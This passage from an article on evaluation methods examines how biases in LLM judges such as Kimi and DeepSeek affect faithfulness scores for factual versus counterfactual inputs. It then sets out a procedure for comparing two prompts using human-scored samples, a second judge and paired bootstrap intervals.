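Kimi scored the factual texts 0.35 points higher than people did, the fictional texts 0.25 higher and the counterfactual texts 0.16 higher. The bias for counterfactual data minus the bias for factual data is 0.16 − 0.35, or −0.19. This difference is nearly four times as large as the penalty in Kimi's scores, and in the same direction. Scores from a judge with this bias would show a penalty even if the models were equally faithful to factual and counterfactual data.

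Subtracting the bias from Kimi's result would turn the penalty of 0.049 into an advantage of 0.14 for counterfactual data, but that correction would not be reliable. The researchers chose the human-scored texts to include many low scores, and a judge's bias on difficult texts may differ from its bias on typical ones. The estimate of the bias is also imprecise. The published agreement figures imply that the gap between Kimi's score and the human score has a standard deviation of about one point. With 216 texts per condition, the margin of error on the difference in bias is about ±0.19, as large as the difference itself. The data therefore do not show whether false inputs made the models any less faithful, though they make a large effect unlikely for facts of this kind.

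The researchers also told each judge which kind of data it was looking at. DeepSeek's scores for counterfactual texts rose by 0.25, while those for factual texts hardly changed. This suggests that DeepSeek had marked some texts down because their content was false, despite instructions not to. But the extra information also reduced DeepSeek's agreement with people. Kimi's average rose by only 0.05, which could be random variation between runs.

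### How to compare two prompts

These results support the following procedure for comparing two prompts or two input formats, A and B.

1. **Use the same inputs for both.** Run the model on every input with A and with B. Check that both versions contain the same information, and report the length of the texts and the number of failed outputs for each.
2. **Have people score a sample from each condition.** Choose the texts at random, hide which condition they came from and do not use them to improve the judge's instructions. Calculate the judge's bias separately for A and B.
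3. **Score all the texts with a second judge**, preferably from another model family. If the judges disagree about the size of the difference, give both results and use the human scores to decide which is more credible.
4. **Put an interval on the difference.** Use a paired bootstrap that draws whole inputs. If the result is corrected for the judge's bias, the interval also has to include the uncertainty in that correction.

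The number of human-scored texts usually limits how small an effect a study can detect. If the judge's scores and the human scores differ as much as they did for Kimi, measuring the difference in bias to within 0.05 points would take about 3,000 human-scored texts per condition. A random sample would probably need fewer, because most texts would be easy and would get a 5 from both the judge and the humans. A few hundred texts per condition are enough to check a difference as large as the one between the basketball log and JSON, but not a difference of 0.049 points on a five-point scale.
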